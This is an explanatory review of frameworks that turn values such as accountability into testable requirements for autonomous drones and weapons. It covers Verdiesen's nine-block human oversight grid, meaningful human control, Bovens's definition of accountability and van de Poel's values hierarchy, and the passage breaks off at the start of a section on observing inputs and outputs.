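# Frameworks that translate governance values into observable behaviour and technical requirements for autonomous systems

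## Values, norms, requirements and the three layers of an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a drone that plans its own route, a car that steers itself, or a weapon that selects targets by criteria someone has set. Legislators, ministries and professional bodies want such machines to be safe, fair, lawful and subject to human oversight, and they write these values into laws, mandates and codes of conduct. Engineers need conditions they can test a system against. The frameworks in this field are methods for turning the values into testable conditions, and for tracing a test back to the values behind it when somebody asks why it exists.

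Suppose a fire service buys a drone to search for missing people. The city's mandate requires the service to keep the drone's use accountable but gives no further detail. An engineer can't tell from this what to build. Should the drone record its position, and how often? Must someone approve each flight? Who reads the records, and what happens if they look wrong? Two competent engineers could answer these questions differently in good faith.

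### From a value to something a person can check

A value is something general that people consider worth protecting or promoting, such as safety, privacy or accountability. Researchers differ in how broadly they define the term. *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024), a doctoral thesis written with the support of the Royal Netherlands Army, gives two definitions. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. A looser definition, from design research, is whatever a person or group considers important in life. Schwartz's definition has the advantage of accounting for competition between values. For example, a fire service that values both privacy and the rescue of missing people will eventually have to rank them.

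A norm is a prescription that commands, permits or forbids a kind of action for the sake of a value. A requirement is a concrete, testable condition on a system, its operators or its procedures. An observable is an action, input, output or record that a person outside the system can check.

In the fire service the value is accountability. One norm that serves it is that the service must be able to explain every flight afterwards. That norm is too broad to test, so the service narrows it to say that an officer must approve the route before take-off and, after landing, compare it with the route flown. The requirements are that the drone does not take off without a named officer's dated approval, that it stores its position once a second, and that the officer files the comparison within a day. The observables are the approval, the position record and the filed comparison, all of which an inspector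 can ask for without knowing anything about the drone's software.

Traceability is the ability to follow this chain in both directions. An engineer unsure whether one position a second is enough can go up to the norm and check whether that interval would let anyone explain the flight. A councillor who wants to know what the service does about accountability can go down to the officer's signature. People decide on these links rather than deduce them. Somebody decided, for example, that for this drone in this city, a signed route counts as human approval. This is a counts-as rule, which means that in a given context, people accept meeting one condition as meeting a more abstract one. The rule may fail in a different context. If the officer signs forty routes at the start of a shift, the signatures look the same but are much weaker evidence of human approval.

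### Why the machine alone is the wrong unit

Two of the fire service's three requirements apply to the officer, and only the position record applies to the drone itself. Even a flawless drone would not be accountable if nobody in the service opened its records. Writers on the subject therefore analyse the socio-technical system, meaning the machine together with the people, procedures and institutions involved in its use.

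The usual way to divide an autonomous system into three layers comes from cyber security. In *Wat maakt cyber security anders dan informatiebeveiliging?*, the Delft professor Jan van den Berg (2015) asked how cyber security differs from information security, the older discipline that protects the availability, confidentiality and integrity of information. He argued that information security has the wrong starting point. Information technology is nearly meaningless without a context, so we should protect the activities it makes possible, such as paying a bill, running a water supply or sending a message. He therefore divided cyberspace into three layers. The technical layer enables these activities. The socio-technical layer consists of the activities themselves, in which people and technology interact. People can and must steer both from the governance layer.

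For more detail, the article cites *On (the emergence of) cyber security science and its challenges* (van den Berg, van Zoggel and colleagues, 2015). That paper comes from a NATO symposium in Tallinn in October 2014, so the model may be slightly older than the Dutch article that scholars usually credit for it.

*A Basic Set of Mental Models* (van den Berg, 2020), a later English version, gives everyday examples. Someone paying by card checks the amount, shields the keypad and reads the receipt, and none of these precautions is a property of the payment terminal. Malware that spreads on portable drives calls for a measure in each layer: software that scans a drive before anyone can read from it, users who decline to plug in an unfamiliar one, and an organisational rule about such drives.

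When applied to autonomous systems, the technical layer is the machine, with its inputs, internal feedback and outputs. The socio-technical layer consists of the people who configure, operate and are responsible for the machine, and their interactions with it. The governance layer consists of the institutions that set mandates, supervise and demand accountability. For the fire service, the technical layer is the drone with its position recorder, the socio-technical layer is the officer and the crew, and the governance layer is the city council, the aviation authority and the courts.

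The three layers do not fit autonomous systems perfectly. In the 2020 version, van den Berg allows that information technology that makes its own decisions may belong in the socio-technical layer too. Choosing a route is one such decision, and pilots used to make it. Researchers who apply the layers to drones and weapons nevertheless keep the machine in the technical layer. That seems the better choice for their purpose, since the socio-technical layer then contains only people, who can be questioned.

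A second division is by time, into the phases before, during and after deployment. Before deployment, people set the goal, test the machine, train the crew and give permission. During deployment, the machine acts, and people watch and intervene as far as they can. Afterwards, they inspect the records and judge what happened. How much people can do in each phase depends on the machine. Verdiesen adopts a definition from two Dutch advisory councils under which an autonomous weapon's attack, once launched, "cannot be stopped by human intervention". People can control such an attack only before launch, and must reconstruct afterwards what happened. They have more room to intervene during deployment with a search drone that has a working radio link. Verdiesen combines the three layers with the three phases in a grid of nine blocks.

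### Accountability as a relation

In political speech, "accountable" often means little more than "good". Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) complains that the word has become like "a dustbin filled with good intentions". People call an agency accountable when they find it open, fair and responsive, but they share no standard for any of these, so nobody can establish whether an official is subject to accountability.

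Bovens, a professor of public administration writing about the European Union, defines accountability narrowly as (1) a relation between an actor and a forum in which (2) the actor has an obligation (3) to explain and justify (4) its conduct, the forum can (5) pose questions and (6) pass judgement, and (7) the actor may face consequences. All seven elements must be present, and an observer can look for each one, which makes the definition unusually useful for writing requirements.

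The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a superior, a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. It need not be the actor's employer or principal; courts, for example, hold officials to account without having delegated anything to them. The obligation may be formal, as when a law compels an agency to report to its supervisor, or informal, as with a press briefing. An organisation can also impose the obligation on itself by asking for an audit.

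Scholars disagree about the last element, the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens holds that possible consequences separate being held to account from merely supplying information, even if nobody imposes them in a given case. He avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without the power to impose sanctions, and because forums also approve and reward. The consequences do not have to come from the forum. An audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

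By this test, a fire service that publishes its drone's position records on a website is transparent. Bovens counts transparency as a very important precondition of accountability, but no particular forum has to look at the website. The service becomes accountable when it must answer to someone such as an inspector, who can ask why the drone crossed a school playground and have its permit suspended.

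Bovens does not discuss machines, but a machine hardly fits his definition of the actor. A drone can store and transmit data, but it cannot owe anyone a justification, and a bad verdict has no consequences for it. A United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons took a similar position in 2018. Verdiesen quotes its guiding principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

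Accountability in this sense comes after a decision, and Bovens treats consultation beforehand as something separate. He adds that accountability also influences decisions in advance, because people expect to have to answer for them. An officer who expects an inspector to read the comparison of the two routes has a reason to examine the first route more closely before signing it.

### What "autonomous" means

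Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone also treat autonomy as a relation. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) distinguished between an agent's autonomy from environmental stimuli and its autonomy from other agents. Verdiesen gives the pair's 2003 formula as "x is autonomous about μ with respect to y", where x is the agent, μ is the goal and y is the party from whom x is independent. In Verdiesen's example, an operator (y) gives a drone (x) the coordinates of a destination, and the drone decides on the route (μ).

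The same drone is not autonomous from the same operator in choosing its destination. It may also lose its freedom over the route when circumstances change, since an agent can be autonomous from another in one context and not in the next, as *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) notes. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) describes an agent that lacks autonomy from others, for a given resource and goal, as dependent on them. To say how autonomous a drone is, one must therefore specify what it is autonomous about and from whom. A NATO report that Verdiesen cites similarly describes machines as autonomous only with respect to certain functions, such as navigation or fuel management.

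The formula yields three kinds of autonomy. An agent has executive autonomy when it can choose the means to a goal that someone else has set. It has goal autonomy when it sets its own goals; Castelfranchi also calls this motivational autonomy and regards it as full autonomy. In Verdiesen's summary, an agent has social autonomy when it can carry out its goals without other agents. A search drone that picks its own path over a forest has executive autonomy. If it needs a second drone to relay its signal, it lacks social autonomy for that task. It would have goal autonomy only if it decided for itself what to search for.

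An earlier paper, *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999), explains why people grant executive autonomy. It distinguishes closed delegation, in which the client specifies every elementary action, from open delegation, in which the client specifies only a result or an abstract task and the agent has to work out the rest. Clients often have to delegate openly because they lack the local, up-to-date knowledge that a complete plan would need. A fire officer, for example, cannot dictate the whole route because no officer knows in advance how the smoke will drift. But the better an agent is at solving problems for itself, the more likely it is to do something other than what the client expected.

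Falcone and Castelfranchi list four options for checking whether the agent did the job. The client can do the check, leave it to the agent, delegate it to a third party, or skip it.

Verdiesen argues that even a "fully autonomous" weapon has at most executive autonomy, because a human sets its goals and decides to deploy it. This is partly true by definition, since the Dutch definition already includes predefined target criteria and a human decision to deploy. The thesis also reviews authors who define autonomy differently. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard call a system autonomous if it can change its internal states without another agent's direct intervention, which covers both simple rule-based programs and learning ones. At Jai Galliott's highest level of autonomy, a machine creates its own tasks, which Verdiesen rejects as unrealistic for the technology of the time.

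The border between means and goals is also not always sharp. A drone that climbs to see over the smoke has set itself a small goal, but it did so to carry out a search that a person ordered, so under Castelfranchi and Falcone's scheme the climb is still a choice of means. This matters for accountability because, as long as a machine's autonomy is only executive, a person or an organisation set the goal, and a forum knows whom to question first.

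Researchers and regulators have developed several approaches to tying autonomous systems to human values. One spreads human oversight across the system's layers and phases. Another treats the system as a black box, where people can see the inputs and outputs but not the internal workings, and checks its behaviour from outside. Others write values as rules that software can check and enforce, treat governance as a feedback control system, or rely on shared standards, indicators and permits. The approaches differ in whether a value survives translation into requirements before deployment, what people can observe and correct during operation, and whether later findings change the rules.

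## Spreading human oversight over three layers and three phases

The best-known demand for human oversight of autonomous machines is called meaningful human control. It comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the British campaign group Article 36 has promoted it since 2013. The main worry is that a weapon might strike the wrong target and leave nobody answerable for the error. Researchers have since extended the idea to automated cars, surgical robots and hiring software. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a survey chapter on the idea, ties it closely to accountability. It argues that if people can prove they met reasonable duties of control at the critical stage, it is clear how to decide who must answer for a failure.

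An engineer cannot tell from the phrase alone what to build. In 2015 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made an early attempt to break it down into three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to act lawfully; and designers have tested the weapon and operators have been properly trained. Verdiesen objects that these components apply to any weapon, autonomous or not.

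### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the idea a philosophical basis by adapting John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility into two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that an investigator be able to trace the system's actions back to at least one person who designs or uses it and has a proper technical and moral understanding of it.

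Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, explain tracking by comparison with a thermometer. The mercury tracks temperature because it moves when the temperature changes and stays still when only the humidity does. A system tracks people's reasons if its behaviour changes when their reasons change. Suppose the fire service wants its search drone to stay away from a school playground to protect the children's privacy, except when the missing person is a child last seen there. A drone that follows a map and always avoids the playground doesn't track the fire service's reasons, because it stays away even when searching for that child.

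Tracing fails if neither the officer who approves the flight nor any engineer who worked on the drone knows that its camera misses people under trees. It also fails if somebody knows this but does not realise that they are responsible for the consequences.

Neither condition requires anyone to operate the system directly, so the philosophical idea of control differs from the everyday one. A drone without a radio link could meet both conditions, provided the people who prepared it had built their reasons into it and understood it well enough.

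### Versions for designers and lawyers

The two conditions leave open questions such as whose reasons count, how a machine should recognise a moral reason, and who checks that the operator understands the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers at Delft University of Technology, tried to answer such questions with four properties that a design team can work on.

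The first is a moral operational design domain. Car makers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions, such as certain roads and weather, in which an automated car can drive itself. Outside them, the human driver is responsible. The moral version covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer, for example, can serve as a weapon, but its morally acceptable use is to drive nails. With software that scores video interviews, an employer may want less discrimination while applicants want a say in how they present themselves. The designers should write down such reasons and the tensions between them. Engineers can enforce some limits with technology such as geofencing, which keeps an aircraft out of a mapped area. Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and cannot easily quantify them. The group therefore wants humans to decide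 when a system may cross such a limit, and whether to use the system at all.

The second property is that the people and the machine have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. A dangerous mismatch arises when a driver believes the car is in control while its software assigns control to the driver.

The third property concerns ability, authority and responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

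responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A driver may have the final authority to take the wheel but cannot exercise that authority if the car sounds its alarm at the last second. The same problem affects a manager who signs off the hiring software's recommendations without examining them and a fire officer who signs forty routes at the start of a shift.

The last property is an explicit link between the machine's actions and human decisions. Anyone who makes a decision with moral implications about the design, policy or use of the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. After an accident, an investigator should be able to identify the human decisions that led to it, so organisations have to log them. The group admits that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition.

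The group developed the four properties through structured brainstorming and illustrated them with two invented cases, the car and the hiring software. It considers each property necessary but all four together insufficient. Each property comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the context. The group also warns that people who fully control a system can still use it unethically.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed a version for weapons that is closer to law. In Verdiesen's summary, they give the human three roles: to stop a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians, to ensure that somebody is criminally responsible if the weapon breaches international law, and to keep machines from making decisions about life, physical integrity and property. They reject a single standard of control for all weapons and write if-then rules instead. The "if" part describes the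 mission, the place and the way the weapon works, and the "then" part prescribes one of five levels of human involvement. At the first level a human selects and attacks every target, and at the fifth a program does both with no human involvement after the planning stage. For example, if a weapon serves only to defend against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, a human must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it. Such a rule is close to a testable requirement, since an inspector can check whether the supervisor and the override exist.

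Steven Umbrello's version, which Verdiesen also summarises, combines two levels of description. One covers planning and target identification, where many people each control part of the decision, and the other covers the engineering of the weapon.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, aims for a version of meaningful human control that applies to any autonomous system. Calvert reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, compared five related concepts after consulting six experts, and derived nine principles. They include tracking and tracing, broad stakeholder involvement, clear roles for human and machine, and redundancy (a backup when control fails).

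Two of Calvert's principles bear directly on institutions. The first, which builds on work by Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio, distinguishes proximal from distal control. A driver has proximal control because their choices affect the car at once. Designers, regulators and society have distal control, which works more slowly, through design choices, rules and norms. The second principle applies the same distinction to updating. Proximal updating happens when a user gains experience or a machine learns from its own operation. In distal updating, an outside party such as a manufacturer or regulator deliberately changes the software, the training or the rules.

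Calvert's diagram has the machine and its user at the centre, with a remote supervisor at the edge of this inner circle. The middle layer contains designers, trainers and the surroundings, and the outer layer contains government, regulators and society. To apply the framework, an analyst identifies the parties around a particular system, asks what each can control, and then checks the tracing and tracking conditions. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture, because the analyst must define and validate the relevant human reasons anew for each system. The paper checks the framework against its own principles and sketches a use in healthcare, but does not test it on a working system.

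### From control to oversight

Verdiesen developed her Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework with her supervisors, Virginia Dignum and Filippo Santoni de Sio. Santoni de Sio had earlier helped formulate tracking and tracing. Verdiesen gives three reasons why meaningful human control is not enough for autonomous weapons. First, different fields mean different things by "control". Second, the literature on weapons offers no consistent, usable version of the concept. Third, engineers and soldiers normally understand control to include the power to cause or prevent an outcome, and nobody has that power once an autonomous weapon is in flight.

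The last reason is a weak objection to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, since their conditions do not depend on anyone's power to intervene. Verdiesen grants this in her literature review. But that reason explains why she turns to oversight, by which she means institutions and procedures that supervise a system, check its behaviour and demand an account of it.

She distinguishes three kinds of control, one for each layer. In the technical layer, control is a feedback loop in the engineering sense, as when a thermostat compares the room temperature with the setting and switches the heating on or off. In the socio-technical layer, control is the power of one agent to influence another, by setting limits in advance, supervising the work as it happens or demanding an account afterwards. In the governance layer, control is supervision by institutions. Each has a weakness when used alone. A feedback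 loop does not settle who must answer for the result, and theories of influence between people do not explicitly cover intelligent machines. Institutions are often missing. Udo Pesch, whom she cites, observed that engineers work for the market, the state and science but have no clearly defined forum to answer to.

The table lists the nine blocks of Verdiesen's grid and, in brackets, the main instrument she found for each in the Dutch armed forces.

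| | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance layer | 1. Supervision in advance (mission mandate) | 2. Ongoing oversight (targeting process) | 3. Review (post-mission review) |
| Socio-technical layer | 4. Operators' advance measures (rules of engagement) | 5. Operators' ongoing control (forward air controller) | 6. Operators' account (after-action report) |
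| Technical layer | 7. Input (weapon control status) | 8. Feedback (guidance in some missiles) | 9. Output (battle damage assessment) |

In the governance layer, institutions should decide beforehand who must account to whom (block 1), oversee the system while it operates (block 2), and be able to demand an account and impose sanctions afterwards (block 3). For the fire service, the city's mandate belongs in block 1 and an inspector's inquiry in block 3. Block 2 would need an outside body, such as an aviation authority that monitors the flights live. Verdiesen found no process for this block in the academic literature.

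In the socio-technical layer, operators should set suitable limits and know what the machine can and cannot do (block 4). During use they should understand what it is doing and be able to interact with it (block 5), and afterwards they should be able to inspect its behaviour and account for it (block 6). In the technical layer, the machine should accept the right input, such as the boundaries of a search area (block 7). It should check its results against its goal (block 8) and produce output that people can verify, for example by checking whether the machine crossed a boundary (block 9).

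### How faults spread, and three accountability gaps

Each block supplies information to others, so a fault in one can spread. If the crew enters the wrong boundary for the search area (block 7), the drone will steer accurately within the wrong area (block 8), and its record will show that it stayed inside the boundary it was given (block 9). Unless the officer compares the record with the approved plan, they will report no deviation (block 6), and the inspector will have no reason to ask questions (block 3).

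Faults also spread from the governance layer. Verdiesen thinks supervision in advance (block 1) has the widest influence, since it affects everything down to the machine's output. However, she pays most attention to what happens when oversight is missing during deployment (block 2). No institution then supervises how the operators exercise their control (block 5). When the operators later account for what happened (block 6), the forum that reviews their account (block 3) cannot independently confirm it. Verdiesen worked out these dependencies by reasoning, so they show where a fault could spread but not how often it does.

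The layers also yield three accountability gaps, which are ways in which nobody ends up giving a proper account.

- A technical accountability gap arises when people cannot retrieve information about the machine's decisions, so that even a willing operator has nothing to explain them with.
- A socio-technical accountability gap arises when the information exists and an expert could interpret it, but the operators lack the skill or knowledge. They may also lack the motivation, if nobody is likely to ask.
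- A governance accountability gap arises when the operators could give a good account but no institution presses them for one. Junior staff then also lack protection against blame for decisions or omissions higher up.

The distinction matters in practice because each gap needs a different remedy. A better recorder will not help if the fire service's crew cannot read the drone's records, and training the crew to read them will not make the service accountable if no inspector ever asks for them.

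### The Dutch military instruments

Verdiesen mapped the Dutch armed forces' control instruments for weapons in general onto the grid to see whether real organisations fill its nine blocks.

In the governance layer, the United Nations or NATO issues a mission mandate before troops deploy (block 1). The mandate results from political deliberation and describes the mission's tasks, but doesn't specify how weapons may be used. During the mission, the armed forces follow the targeting process (block 2), a repeating six-phase cycle. They set the commander's intent and objectives, develop targets, analyse the available capabilities, decide on and assign forces, plan and carry out the mission, and assess the result. After the mission, parliament receives an evaluation (block 3). The published report covers the rules of engagement and the number of times the forces used weapons. The government sometimes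 orders a second evaluation five years later, but not routinely.

In the socio-technical layer, the instruments before deployment include rules of engagement, command relationships and the area of responsibility (block 4). During the mission, a forward air controller, who directs air attacks, can exercise different levels of control over weapon release (block 5). After each use of a weapon, the unit files an after-action report, which goes through the military police to the public prosecutor (block 6).

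In the technical layer, a weapon control status, set after deliberation, determines the level of control over the weapon (block 7). Some weapons, such as guided missiles, have a feedback loop, but most are fire-and-forget and have none after launch (block 8). Finally, a battle damage assessment establishes whether the attack had the intended effect and what collateral damage it caused (block 9).

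The instruments build on one another. The mandate shapes the rules of engagement, which determine the options for the weapon control status. After an attack, the damage assessment feeds into the after-action report, which should feed into the post-mission review.

Verdiesen found that reviews often do not inform the next mandate, and suggests that divided responsibility may be the cause. A national government conducts the review, but the United Nations or NATO drafts the mandate, and one country's findings are hard to work into a multilateral document. At lower layers, where the armed forces control both the review and the instructions it should inform, lessons are applied more often. For instance, the armed forces can adjust the rules of engagement after reading the after-action reports. Verdiesen recommends using reviews to inform mandates at the top layer and later proposes a feedback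 model for doing so. She does not count how many reviews failed to influence a mandate, so the pattern is plausible but its extent is unknown.

The most doubtful entry in the Dutch grid is the targeting process in block 2. The armed forces use it to direct their own operations, and no independent institution monitors it. Soldiers who break military law answer to a military court, but only afterwards. The process therefore looks more like operator control at a higher rank than oversight by a separate body. Verdiesen herself notes the lack of independence and writes in her final chapter that an oversight mechanism still seems to be missing from this block.

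### What changes when the weapon is autonomous

Verdiesen argues that an autonomous weapon has at most executive autonomy. If so, most of the human oversight in the grid remains. People still issue a mandate, write rules of engagement and enter target criteria beforehand, and assess the damage, report and review afterwards. The weapon also adds to the feedback block (8), because it runs its own feedback loop, which many conventional weapons lack.

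Two blocks are empty. Block 5, the operators' ongoing control, is empty almost by definition. The operator of a weapon that chooses its own means does not specify its actions, and under the definition Verdiesen uses, nobody can stop the attack after launch. Operators may be able to intervene with a partly autonomous weapon, but its speed and complexity make it uncertain how effective they would be. Verdiesen links this empty block to the socio-technical accountability gap. Block 2, ongoing oversight, is empty because no independent institution monitors what the weapon does during deployment. This corresponds to the governance accountability gap.

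Neither gap is entirely new, since nobody can call back an artillery shell and conventional weapons also lack an independent monitor during deployment. Autonomy makes the gaps matter more because the weapon, rather than a gunner, selects the target, at a time when nobody can correct the choice.

Verdiesen and her supervisors considered three places for a new mechanism. An institution could monitor the weapon during deployment (block 2), using methods that might come from research on policy and organisations. Operators could get a new form of ongoing control (block 5), which might be based on the broader versions of meaningful human control. Or engineers could build into the weapon a mechanism that controls its goal (block 8), as policymakers and engineers often mention. Since the blocks depend on one another, any of these would probably also require changes before and after deployment. In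 her thesis, Verdiesen turns to the Glass Box method, which translates values into norms and checks a system's inputs and outputs against them.

### Whether rival accounts leave out institutions

Verdiesen claims that the versions by Amoroso and Tamburrini, Umbrello, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues all focus on the interaction between human and machine. She places them in the socio-technical layer and concludes that they "disregard the governance layer". If she is right, the grid covers a layer that they leave out.

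Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues state that meaningful human control also concerns the design of social and institutional practices around the machine. They list training, oversight procedures, administrative discretion and policy among the things that shape people's ability and authority. They also want organisations to log policy decisions so that an investigator can trace an outcome to those decisions. Verdiesen describes Umbrello's planning level as including a network of decision-makers far larger than one operator and one weapon. She also reports that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow a company, a society or a state to exercise meaningful human control.

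Calvert makes the reply explicitly. He equates Verdiesen's narrow notion of meaningful human control, which covers one operator with one machine, with proximal control, and her broad notion with distal control. He then argues that later work, partly his own, has shown that distal control includes the institutional dimension she finds missing. He also points out that Verdiesen and her co-authors proposed the broad notion to fill some of the gaps in their grid.

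So "disregard" is too strong, but part of the criticism is right. An institution can influence a machine without holding anybody to account. In Calvert's diagram, regulators make rules and oversee the operating environment, and society exerts pressure when something goes wrong. Neither role is a forum in Bovens's sense. An investigator could use the links that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues demand to find out who made a decision, but the links do not establish to whom that person must answer. Verdiesen's review block (3) explicitly requires such a forum, and her grid also specifies when it must act.

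The rival accounts cover things the grid leaves out. None of the nine Dutch instruments is addressed to the manufacturer, whereas Calvert gives designers and manufacturers their own role, including responsibility for later updates. The grid also has no rule for matching responsibility to ability, so an organisation could fill all nine blocks and still blame an operator who had no time to react. A designer could use the grid to identify which institution or person has a task in each phase, and the four properties to check whether they can carry it out.

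### How far researchers have tested the grid

The evidence for the grid is thin, as Verdiesen acknowledges. While drafting it, she asked academic, military and industry experts for feedback at presentations and in group discussions, and revised it in response. She also conducted three expert interviews, one of them with a professor at Delft University of Technology about the grid's academic relevance. The other two were with an applied researcher at the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR and with two operators from the air force's drone squadron. In those two, her questions about drones covered how crews plan, carry out and evaluate current missions, and she used the answers to build a simulation.

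Parts of the work appeared in peer-reviewed journals, but Verdiesen says she ran out of time for a structured, rigorous evaluation. She applied the grid to only one case, an airborne autonomous weapon in a tactical setting, and expects that an operational or strategic setting might reveal other problems. She recommends that researchers try it next in automated vehicles, firefighting and disaster relief.

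The interviews and comments show that experts found the grid intelligible and worth improving, but they cannot show that organisations that fill the nine blocks hold people to account better than those that do not. Several analysts could test this by independently assigning the failures in past accidents to blocks, then checking whether they agree and whether the grid reveals causes that the original investigations missed.

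Calvert's later paper, from 2025, uses the grid but does not test it in this way. He considers the grid limited by its focus on accountability for weapons, but sees value in its three layers for other autonomous systems and connects them with the tracing condition. His own principles then use the distinction between governance, socio-technical and technical systems. Both frameworks come from Delft University of Technology, where Verdiesen, Calvert, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues all worked, as did van den Berg, from whom the three layers come. Their agreement on the layers is therefore weaker support than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

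## Translating values into norms and checking behaviour from outside

The Glass Box method, which Verdiesen used for the empty blocks in her grid, starts by translating values into norms. That step builds on the values hierarchy, a tool for designers that the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed in 2013.

### The values hierarchy

A values hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes two ways of moving through it. Designers move down by specification, adding content that makes a general value usable in a particular setting. They move up by asking what a requirement is for. They can start at either end, and starting at the bottom helps with an existing product whose makers never wrote down their values.

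Van de Poel's best-known example is housing for laying hens. Engineers first designed battery cages to produce eggs cheaply. When European governments also wanted to protect animal welfare, they drew on ethology, the study of how animals behave in natural surroundings, to find out what welfare meant for a hen. Its findings led to norms such as enough living space, a nest to lay in, a perch, and freedom to scratch and bathe in dust. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's account of one of van de Poel's lectures, gives the requirements for living space: at least 450 cm² of floor per hen, which is less than a sheet of A4 paper, and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. An inspector can check the floor area with a tape measure.

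The upward link runs in only one direction. The floor area exists for the sake of living space, and living space for the sake of welfare, but nobody protects a hen's welfare for the sake of its floor area. The link also helps justify the requirement, since a farmer who asks why the cage must be so large can trace the reason up to animal welfare. But a sound value does not justify every figure placed under it. If a hen cannot turn round comfortably in 450 cm², the importance of animal welfare does not justify that figure.

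Knowledge of hens narrows the range of possible figures, but nobody can deduce the exact one, so somebody has to decide how much space is enough. Later versions of the same norm set different figures. *Comparison housing systems laying hens* (van Niekerk and van Horne, 2009) lists the minimum areas per hen under a 1999 European directive: 550 cm² in a conventional cage, 750 cm² in an enriched cage and 1,111 cm² in housing without cages. Germany and the Netherlands set 800 cm² for large enriched cages. The European Union later outlawed battery cages. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, cites this as a case where the specification changed but the value stayed the same.

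If the steps are judgements, people need some way to tell good ones from bad. In Verdiesen's summary of van de Poel's criteria, a norm should be an appropriate and sufficient response to the value. If the value is animal welfare, a norm that hens should lay more eggs is not appropriate. A norm about living space is appropriate but insufficient by itself, because a hen with plenty of room may still have nowhere to nest. In the same summary, a requirement should be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what it aims at and which actions achieve the aim.

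In van de Poel's lecture slides, also titled *Design for values*, requirements are adequate if meeting them counts as an instance of respecting the value. Competent people may disagree about whether it does, and the hierarchy helps them find out what they disagree about, though it does not settle the matter. Two officials who argue over 550 or 750 cm² may share a norm and differ only about a requirement. A critic at the 2018 lecture raised a deeper disagreement by asking whether designers who care about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all. Van de Poel replied that the question matters morally but that his approach does not cover it.

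Before specifying a value, people also have to settle what they mean by it, which van de Poel calls conceptualisation. His example is a health app that has to respect privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, users must be able to choose who sees their data and change their minds later. Under a third conception, contextual integrity, data should go only where people find it fitting, for instance to a doctor but not to an employer. The designers would have to establish norms about data sharing beforehand and build them into the app.

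The Delft Design for Values Institute criticises the usual diagram of the hierarchy for omitting this step, and proposes a fourth level for it. The criticism is fair, because two design teams could specify "privacy" with equal care and still build incompatible apps if they began with different conceptions of privacy. Similarly, regulators who define hen welfare by natural needs will ask for nests and perches, while those who define it by how a hen feels might measure stress.

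### Interpretation and the counts-as rule

*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) turned the hierarchy into a method for checking AI systems. The glass box is a set of explicit norms for a system's inputs and outputs. Everyone can see these norms, even if the system inside is opaque.

In the interpretation stage, people translate a value into norms and the norms into requirements. Unlike ordinary design work, the method makes every lowest-level requirement about an input or output of the machine. It also records each link as a counts-as rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C", which goes back to the philosopher John Searle. For example, a bank and its customers might agree that asking only for data the tax agency already has (X) counts as respecting privacy (Y) from the customer's point of view when somebody applies for a mortgage (C).

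Verdiesen uses drone safety to show why context matters. Soldiers may fly a drone over a nearly empty region, whereas 300 drones flew in formation as a backdrop to the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show. A distance between aircraft that counts as safe over a desert may not count as safe over a populated area.

Counts-as rules also suit computers. Virginia Dignum's lecture *Formal Models Needed?!* explains that asking whether A counts as B in context c is the same as checking an implication:

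assumptions of c, together with A, imply B

Existing logic software can do this in reasonable time. Dignum separates rules that hold by definition, which she calls constitutive, from those that hold in the context, which she calls classificatory. For a fire service, "a route signed by an officer is an approved route" would be constitutive if the service's regulations define approval that way. If the service also assumes that officers study every route before approving it, "a signed route is a studied route" would be classificatory. Software can confirm that the second rule follows from the first and the assumption, but not that officers study the routes.

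Because the rules are explicit, people can dispute them one by one. Dignum lists several grounds for contesting an automated decision. The facts may be wrong, as when the system treats an employed person as unemployed. The developers may have chosen the wrong norm or implemented it badly. Or the counts-as rule may not fit, as when the system assumes that someone's grown-up children are dependants.

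Dignum's own example of a norm hierarchy shows how much can be lost between levels. The value is fairness in hiring, the norm is equality, and the requirement is that women and men have the same probability of getting the job:

P(job | female) = P(job | male)

If 100 women and 100 men apply and the employer hires ten of each, the requirement is met, even if the employer refused to tell any of the rejected women why it turned them down. In his slides, Van de Poel warns against this kind of metric, which computer scientists often use, because it has no clear connection to philosophical conceptions of fairness and ignores things like fair procedure. He recommends starting from the concerns specific to the setting and moving back and forth between general conceptions and specific metrics. The Glass Box allows this approach, but a team that has to end with something measurable will be tempted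 to start with a metric.

### Observation of inputs and outputs

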